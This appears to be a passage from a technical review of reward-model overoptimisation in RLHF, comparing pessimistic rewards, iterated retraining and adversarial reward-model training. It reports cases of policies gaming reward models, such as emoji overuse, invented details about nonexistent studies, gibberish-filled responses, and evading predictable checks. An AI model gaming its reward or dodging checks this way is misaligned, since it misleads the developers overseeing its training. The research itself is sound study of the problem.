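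| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |

The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty for changing the distribution increases, and approaches the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The five scores here are far from normally distributed, so at β = 0.1 the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score.

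Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, which would give developers one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two values need not match. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 used in one of their ensemble runs. The 2026 paper reports no training runs, so nobody has shown that a penalty this large trains a good policy. Estimating the variance from five models is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71%.

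The same paper shows that pessimism doesn't follow from probability theory alone. A common Bayesian reading of RLHF leads to the formula with both signs reversed, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the estimated reward of responses whose reward is uncertain. It would give the bad response 2.78, above its mean. The pessimistic version is preferable because optimisation selects for overrated responses.

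### A supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a form of pessimism that is easy to train. Their adversary chooses a whole reward model r to minimise

preference loss + η · (average r of the policy − average r of a baseline − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

and the policy π tries to make this minimum as large as possible. The adversary can lower the policy's score cheaply only where the comparisons say little, because elsewhere the preference loss would rise. The baseline is there because comparisons determine only differences between scores.

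Under some conditions, the order of the two players doesn't matter, so one can first find the best policy for each reward model. This is the familiar KL-penalised optimum, π_r, which satisfies r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the preference loss into DPO's loss, and the rest reduces to a constant plus

−ηβ · log π(baseline response),

averaged over baseline responses. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, the method amounts to running DPO while continuing to imitate those responses.

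Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO's loss again doesn't constrain the response missing from the data, so a policy that gives the first and third responses half the time each minimises the loss. That policy's average reward is 0.5, down from the reference policy's 0.675. With the supervised term added, the policy that minimises the loss always gives the first response.

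Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to that of Zhu and colleagues, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n if the comparisons cover the policy to be matched. Swapping the order of the players requires a condition that linear reward models meet but neural networks may not.

The experimental evidence is modest. The researchers trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters with and without the supervised term, and GPT-4 compared 150 pairs of answers for each model. The new method won 56% and 54% of the comparisons against DPO, but the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. It also scored slightly higher than DPO on two chat benchmarks with both models.

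The researchers also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability during training, which they interpret as less overoptimisation. But the added term directly rewards a higher probability for these responses, and Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO policies improve at first while the probability of preferred responses fell. A better test would measure response quality throughout a long training run.

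### Distrusting uncertain updates

Developers can also apply pessimism without changing the reward scores, by keeping the policy closer to its starting point where the scores are uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its estimated reward. They trained GPT-2 on the mean score of ten reward models, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with the ordinary one. A larger reward model rated 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the new one. Average reward did not differ significantly between the two groups.

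Banerjee and colleagues also found smaller risks with two other language models, but those experiments are less informative about real reward models. A language model supplied a range of plausible scores for each response, and the researchers drew the reward at random from that range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore entirely random, and the method had exact limits on their size.

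Ono and colleagues apply pessimism to each response's effect on training. Their algorithm draws several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage A, here its score minus the group's average. An error that flips the sign of A pushes the policy the wrong way. The smallest change to the weights of the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score, and h̄ is the group's average list. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their lists lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training encourages the first response less strongly and discourages the second.

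A single adversary for the whole batch would be simpler, but it applies its correction in one shared direction and can't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written reference response.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
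| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Three reward models, variance rule | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| One adversary for all responses | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Separate adversary for each response | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

Separate adversaries helped most where ordinary training achieved little or did harm. They made no real difference to the Qwen summaries, where the method from Dai and colleagues did best, at 78.3%. The variance rule left the Pythia policy worse than it started, and larger reward models did not fix this. Pessimism based on a poor uncertainty estimate can therefore give worse results than using no pessimism at all.

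In the Pythia runs, the method ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached even at its peak, so early stopping alone would not have matched it. But it did not replace the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with or without the method when the KL weight was 0.001. The method also does not account for errors in the size of an advantage, although one badly overrated response can raise the group's average enough to flip the signs of the other responses' advantages.

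### Caps and targets

Limiting the range of scores requires no estimate of uncertainty. If all scores lie within a range of 1 point, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of one response relative to another by at most e^(1/β). In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a 1-point range would have kept the overrated type of response to at most 18% of the output instead of 97%. The same limit applies to how much the policy can favour excellent responses.

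A smoother version replaces the score with the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference response. A score 3 points above the reference's gives a probability of 95.3%, and a score 6 points above gives 99.8%. The policy then gains little from raising already high scores further, but it can still exploit errors among moderate ones.

Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a target for the average reward. In the version that Dai and colleagues describe, developers first train a policy with no KL penalty and plot its proxy reward against a gold model's scores. The proxy reward at which the gold score peaks becomes the target. A new run then keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while bringing the average reward to the target. In the usual way of solving such problems, the policy maximises

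μ · (average reward − target) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the algorithm raises μ while the reward is below the target and lowers it when the reward is above. For any fixed positive μ, this is the standard RLHF objective with β = 1/μ, so the method is essentially an automatic way to choose β. It needs gold scores to find the target, which is the information developers usually lack. An average can also hide exploitation, since a policy can meet a target of 2 by scoring 4 on half its responses and 0 on the rest.

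### Is uncertainty high where the reward model is wrong?

Pessimism other than caps and targets depends on good estimates of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests four ways to produce them:

- several small output networks on top of one frozen language model
- several low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers
- dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the score changes
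- a Bayesian output layer, which calculates uncertainty from how well the training comparisons covered a response's features

Each method gives every response a score with an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses being compared don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the small output networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

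The estimates were reasonably calibrated on a standard benchmark, meaning predicted probabilities roughly matched how often people chose each response. But *RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rises on the responses an optimised policy finds. Estimates can be right on average and still be far too confident about those responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues concluded about ensembles.

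Ono and colleagues provide some evidence that their measure, Δ, is related to actual errors. Among the starting policy's responses, those with a larger Δ were more likely to have an advantage with the same sign under both the reward model and the gold model. Later in training, they checked only that Δ still predicted how easily changes to the whole reward model would flip the sign. That check can't establish that the sign is correct, because a wrong sign can also be hard to flip.

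### Can caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking during later online training. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO on general chat preferences, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, from least to most conservative. They then trained each copy online on school-level maths problems, with the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and checked its answers against the answer key.

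Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by dividing the proxy reward by its initial absolute value, subtracting accuracy divided by its initial value, and summing the positive differences over the training run. The damage totalled 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 from the lowest β to the highest. They suggest that conservative training makes responses less varied, which leads the reward models to disagree more and gives the policy more errors to exploit.

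The evidence for this is weak. Each β had only one run, and three results in random order would be in ascending order one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. This is the opposite of reward hacking. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, which is plausible only if one of the starting values was almost zero. The damage totals exclude all these negative values.

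The design also changed two things at once, because the strength of the online KL penalty depended on the same β. The proposed mechanism also has problems. The three policies were almost equally varied before online training (entropies of 0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during it. According to the paper's main text, a higher β reduces entropy, but the proof in its appendix gives the opposite result. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the more conservative policies' responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

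The experiment provides little evidence about pessimistic rewards, because DPO's β limits how far a policy moves and the online stage used the plain mean of the reward models' scores, with no penalty for disagreement. It is still plausible that a cautious offline stage gives little protection against exploitation of a different reward model used later. Testing this would require repeated runs with the same online penalty and a measure of damage that doesn't divide by values near zero.

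## Does retraining the reward model on new human labels solve the problem?

Iterated RLHF, which retrains the reward model on human judgements of what the policy produces after training, reduces overoptimisation considerably. In the most detailed test so far, however, the gains shrank after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Penalties, ensembles and pessimistic estimates are meant to limit the damage from a frozen reward model's errors, whereas retraining is meant to correct those errors. It can't correct them when the human judges also overrate the response.

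### How a round works

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic used the method:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers chat with that policy and choose between two responses at each turn.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model on all of them.
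4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, then return to step 2.

New comparisons are useful because an optimised policy produces its exploits often. In the earlier example, where a rare type of bad response came to make up 97% of the policy's output, about 58 of 1,000 new pairs would compare it with another type. Developers would need about 2.9 million comparisons from the reference policy to get 58 such pairs.

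Suppose people reject the bad response in 42 of the 58 pairs. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices put the bad type log(42/16), or about 1 point, below the others, with a standard error of 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the corrected scores divides the odds of the bad type by more than 10,000. A real reward model might learn a smaller correction from 58 pairs mixed into 100,000 older ones. Training will also push the next policy to exploit any remaining errors, including any that retraining has introduced.

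### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues had another reason to collect new comparisons. Their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, partly because the data contained few very good responses. Policies trained with RLHF could supply more of them.

The researchers collected 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness using their starting model, and another 52,000 using a system that usually picked the best of 16 responses. They then collected 22,000 more using a series of RLHF policies, which they updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once. The final reward model was less accurate at comparing better responses, even though it had been trained on them. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time on the starting model's responses, 70% on the best-of-16 responses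 and 67% on those from the RLHF policies.

Bai and colleagues also devised a test for overoptimisation that needs no new labels. They split the comparisons collected before the weekly updates in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training gave clearly higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, such as a preference for padding learned from the same crowdworkers, so agreement between the scores doesn't prove that a policy is still improving.

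Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly updates to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model that used the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and another with a reward model that used the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

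This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons from the starting model. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling. The reward model's predictions were also still unreliable after retraining, since crowdworkers' ratings of the updated policies didn't match the predicted improvement.

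### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate how much several rounds could help. In the law, a policy that moves a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches a gold reward of d · (a − b log d). Now divide the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

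R = d · (a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. With the earlier invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, a policy that moves a distance of 9 (81 nats) gets these results:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 8.6 |

With two rounds, each stops at about the distance where the gold reward peaks. With more rounds, the policy trains only in the early phase, where quality improves fastest.

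These figures are extrapolated from single-round experiments, and Gao and colleagues did not train policies over several rounds to check them. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that four rounds of 2.25 take the policy a distance of 9 from its starting point. The assumption about a and b is doubtful, because Bai and colleagues found that responses become harder to tell apart as they improve.

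The formula also can't hold for a large number of rounds, because it implies that the gold reward grows without limit as k increases. This happens because the underlying law has an infinitely steep slope at zero distance. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once rounds become too short, but don't know at what length. Even where it holds, retraining doesn't recover the reward lost to random noise, which affects a and so recurs in every round.

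### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment that the formula lacked. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Some experiments used 160-million-parameter reward models. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

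The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds pooled |
| Reward | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all reward models; average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
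| Starting policy | Supervised model; latest policy; a blend of the latest policy's weights and its own starting weights | Supervised model |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward at these distances, whichever data they used. Pooling the data gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest data alone.

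The improvement in the reward model trained only on the latest data is the clearest evidence that new comparisons help. That model was trained on 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement. The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret because the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and the study includes no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised policy alone. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely learned anything from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so having more data may explain much of the gain.

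When the reward models had 70 million parameters, combining old and new ones did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the results from pooled data. Combining models requires scoring every response with all of them, whereas pooling data requires longer training in each round.

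The choice of starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had gone wrong. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to unlearn its exploits. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety after long training. A policy that gives almost the same response every time produces pairs that contain little information, and it rarely samples a better response that training could reinforce. Blending the weights produced steady improvement on average but could not correct the most overoptimised runs. Restarting from the supervised model avoids the problem, but it also discards real improvements along with the exploits.

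When data was pooled and the policy restarted, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed slight overoptimisation in the fourth. Average scores understated the problem, because the full distributions of proxy and gold scores again differed increasingly at large KL divergences in every round, most rapidly in the first.

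The results support the formula's prediction that retraining helps, but not the size of the gain. If a and b stayed constant, four equally long rounds would each add the same amount, with no levelling off. However, the experiment is not a clean test, because the formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next and stops each round early. In the experiment, every round was long, and the best policies restarted each time. With the constants above, the formula predicts that any round longer than 148 nats lowers the gold reward. The failure of the continued policies may therefore support shorter rounds as much as restarting. Neither study tested many short rounds with a continuing policy.

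These were also small models, and the simulated judge made none of the mistakes that human judges do.

### What developers report

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of retraining in a commercial product. Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers repeatedly deployed a version, had annotators compare responses in conversations with it, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new 70-billion-parameter reward models. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the characters. Engagement differs from answer quality, but Meta could measure it directly in week-long trials with randomly assigned users.

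The table shows how often each reward model predicted annotators' choices in batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each model was trained on all the data up to the date in its row.

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
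| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that was 72.5% accurate on its own batch of comparisons was only 57.2% accurate on comparisons collected less than a month later. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of reading finished conversations, accuracy on later batches was close to chance. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch without reducing it on the old ones, which is a practical reason to pool the batches.

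The changing policy may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. If it were, reward models should get steadily worse on later batches, but the September model was about equally inaccurate on all three. Accuracy could also fall because the batches differ in their conversations or in the kinds of response compared.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, shows that a recently retrained reward model can still be exploited within a single round. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the trial with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

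Nie and colleagues responded by limiting optimisation in each round, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' case for short rounds. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% under the reward model and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The three later versions stayed within the limit and increased engagement again, but the threshold is based on one failure and a few successes, so it may not suit other products.

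Version 12 also used far more emojis. The developers reduced them in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix. Retraining the reward model would not always fix such a habit. In one experiment, the developers removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

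Other developers reuse existing preference data or reward models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reward model on human preference data from an earlier project, then using a relatively strong KL penalty to keep RL training stable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe that avoids new human annotation, uses a publicly available reward model, so the reward model's training data did not come from the policy trained against it.

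Sources differ on whether developers usually retrain the reward model. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations collect preferences once and train the reward model on that fixed dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models. Both may be right, since a company with a live product has a steady supply of conversations and a reason to keep improving the model, while a research project or a one-off release often has neither.

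### Labels and delays

Retraining in short rounds is difficult mainly because human labelling is slow compared with policy training. Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks, or roughly 4,400 a week. The batches in Meta's table are 25 to 41 days apart. A policy can overoptimise against the reward model long before the next batch arrives.

Training also takes time and computation, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) recommends updating the policy infrequently and collecting a large batch of labels between updates. Larger batches mean fewer training runs but give the policy more time to exploit each reward model.

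*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of collecting labels for a 9-billion-parameter policy at Google DeepMind. A much larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices. One method collected all its labels from the starting policy. Another retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 labels, using all the data so far. Retraining periodically did better, and shorter intervals help more, but each interval requires another full round of training.

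The researchers avoided this by making small updates to both models after every 64 labels. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which encouraged every sampled response slightly more than its score alone would.

The most efficient version, which also chose which responses to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. At Anthropic's 2022 pace, collecting the larger set would take about 45 weeks and the smaller set less than five. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends their curves far beyond the data. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the results show how quickly a policy can learn the simulator's preferences,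 not whether people would like the responses.

### Which comparisons to buy

Asghari and colleagues' method draws 16 responses to a prompt and predicts people's choices between them with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. People then label the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The least useful was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them would reveal almost nothing.

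Pessimistic methods use the same kind of disagreement to steer the policy away from uncertain responses, whereas this method uses it to choose which responses people label, which can eventually remove the uncertainty. But the 100 networks share one underlying language model, so they may all give the same exploit similarly inflated scores, and the method would then never select it for labelling. Also labelling some randomly chosen responses from the current policy would guard against this.

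Developers can also save labels by not asking several people about every training pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then compared reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair with others trained only on unanimous pairs. Both kinds of model were right about 71% of the time on unanimous test pairs, up from 67% before training. On test pairs with a single random label, training seemed to make almost no difference to accuracy. For subjective preferences, single labels may therefore be good enough for training, while repeated labels are worth collecting for the test set. Questions of fact may need more agreement.

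Another way to use new judgements is to put them directly into the reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked a random share of training responses by replacing the proxy score with a gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Raising the share of checked responses from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks. The more frequent checks required ten times as many judgements, so the result mainly shows that larger penalties are a poor substitute for frequent checks.

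Random checks worked as well, per check, as checks aimed at responses that two reward models scored very differently. With the targeted checks, slightly more responses than expected scored just below the threshold for a check. Wang and colleagues treat this as a first sign that policies can learn to avoid a predictable rule.

People can also reject an exploit only if a prompt brings it out. The prompts in that study rarely contained false premises, so the researchers separately asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Two starting policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, rising to 97% and 100% after training against a reward model that favoured confident specifics. More comparisons on the original prompts would have given people few chances to penalise this behaviour.

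## Can the reward model be updated without new human labels?

Human labelling is slow compared with policy training, so several methods update the reward model without new human labels. Whether such an update can correct an error depends on its source of information. For example, if the reward model overrates padded answers, an update that uses only the old comparisons and the reward model's own scores adds no new evidence about whether people like padding. An answer key or a second model could provide some, though a second model also makes mistakes. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the most direct method, in which a language model replaces the human annotators and evaluates the current policy's responses.

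### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. The method addresses a problem that more data from the reference policy can't fix.

When a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training can only find the best fit to the training data. In the earlier example of answer length, the straight line fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words rose by 0.5 points per 100 words, and more answers in that range would give the same line. But once the policy writes answers of 500 to 700 words, past the peak in true quality, the best line falls by 0.5 points per 100 words. Statisticians call the usual estimate inconsistent here because even unlimited data from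 the reference policy would not produce the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses.

Importance weighting addresses this by multiplying the loss on each comparison of responses A and B by

w = π(A) · π(B) / (π_ref(A) · π_ref(B)).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to produce both responses in a comparison, that comparison gets nine times the weight. With this weighting, the loss on the old comparisons equals, on average, the loss on comparisons drawn from the current policy. The policy's probabilities determine how much each old comparison counts, but the reward model still learns about preferences only from the old labels.

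The weights become unusable when the policy has changed a lot. In another earlier example, one type of bad response grew from 1 in 100,000 of the policy's outputs to 97%, and only two of 100,000 comparisons included it. Those two would each get a weight of about 2,900, while nearly all the others would get about 0.001. Two human choices would then carry more than 98% of the total weight, even though annotators often disagree. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound with the same weakness. It grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is ten times larger, keeping the bound the same needs about a hundred times as much data.

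Long responses also produce extreme weights. If every token in two 50-token summaries becomes 10% more likely, the weight is about 14,000. The researchers therefore limited each ratio to 10 in their language-model experiments and raised the result to the power 0.001. With these settings, no weight can exceed about 1.002, and a weight falls to one half only if the policy has become roughly 2^1,000 times less likely to produce the pair. The comparisons thus count almost equally, so it is doubtful that reweighting explains much of the improvement.

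The full method did improve on PPO in every setting tested. It retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, moves the KL reference to the latest policy and resets the value function. With a 1-billion-parameter policy writing summaries, an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. For a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, the figures were 69.5% and 66.1%. The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, with one summarisation run each:

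| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

The results are good evidence for the combined method but weak evidence that reweighting itself helps. Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points in the main experiment. No run used a retrained but unweighted reward model, and making the weights more unequal by raising the power to as much as 0.03 did not improve the results.

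The same paper tests a way to create labels without people. The method samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with equivalent meanings, and treats a response from the largest group as better than one from outside it. It did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Agreement among a policy's responses is a poor guide to quality when the policy repeats the same exploit.

### Using the policy's hidden states

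In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, a method that also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token. They had found that hidden states were more similar between two preferred responses, or two rejected ones, than between a preferred and a rejected response, especially in the deeper layers. An added attention layer extracts information from these states and blends it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The hidden states get more influence as training proceeds.

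After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as preferred and rejected, so the labels come from the reward model itself. It trains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, using the usual preference loss and a second term that widens the differences between scores. If a padded answer gets the highest score, training increases its lead. Any correction has to come from the policy's hidden states, which may reflect distinctions the reward model has not learned.

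The table shows win rates for an 8-billion-parameter chat model and a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Updated on its own labels, without hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Given hidden states but not updated | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Updating on self-generated labels alone barely helped with chat and made the summaries worse, so the hidden states seem to help. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%. The reward model's accuracy also rose, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, on test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 instead of people.

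The evidence that R2M prevents overoptimisation is weaker. Huang and colleagues report that their policies moved further from the reference policy and earned higher rewards, but overoptimised policies do the same. The benchmark results show that the policies improved after training, but not whether they would keep improving in a longer run. A theorem in the paper gives R2M a smaller upper bound on reward error, but this does not guarantee a smaller error, and the theorem assumes that the processed hidden states already resemble those of an ideal response.

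### Joint training with an answer key

Reference answers to maths problems provide an outside check. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to compare a solution with the reference answer and score it from 0 to 1. The model was right about 89% of the time on a benchmark for this task. They then used it to train a policy of the same size on 10,000 problems.

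With the reward model frozen, the policy learned to exploit it at around step 120, even though the reward model had access to the right answer. The average reward rose towards 1.0, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. The paper's results table lists an even lower accuracy of 29.70% for the frozen reward model, compared with the policy's starting accuracy of 54.63%.

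Cooper prevents this with the help of Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the reference answer. On a test set, Math-Verify accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were right. But it rejected 204 of the 549 right solutions, often because their format was unusual. Its acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections. Cooper uses both models and the program at every training step:

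1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm updates the policy using those scores.
3. Math-Verify identifies a correct solution among the 16.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer doesn't match.
5. The reward model trains to score the correct solution above the rewritten one.

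Cooper uses a program, Math-Verify, to supply reliable examples for updating the reward model, which can still give credit for correct answers in formats the program can't read. The average reward stayed around 0.5, and accuracy on MATH500 reached 58.05%. Training on Math-Verify's verdicts alone reached 57.55%, and a half-point difference on 500 problems is too small to show that Cooper is better.

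Cooper's results are strong evidence that updating a reward model can prevent a collapse when an answer key guides the updates. It is less clear why the updates work, because the wrong examples are correct solutions rewritten to be wrong, not the policy's own exploits. Cooper also needs a program that can recognise right answers, and developers who have one can often use it as the reward instead.

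Joint training may be more useful where checks take a lot of work to write. *RLAnything* (2026) applies it to computer-use tasks, which usually need a hand-written script to check each outcome. Training a policy only on the optimised reward model's step-by-step scores worked better than training it on the scripts' results.

### Training against an adversary

For open-ended tasks, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for exploits before policy training begins. They train an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Its reward is

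R₁ − λR₂,

provided the target's score, R₁, is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is around 10. A response that scores 1 and −2 earns 21 points, while one that scores 1 with both models earns −9.

The researchers add about 1,000 of the resulting responses to the preference data, each as the rejected response in a pair with an ordinary one, and retrain the reward model. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find exploits. The new labels are based on the second model's low scores and the assumption that such unusual responses are bad. Four human annotators largely agreed, judging the adversarial response worse in 79 to 100% of pairs, depending on which of three leading reward models was the target. One of these models gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the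 middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

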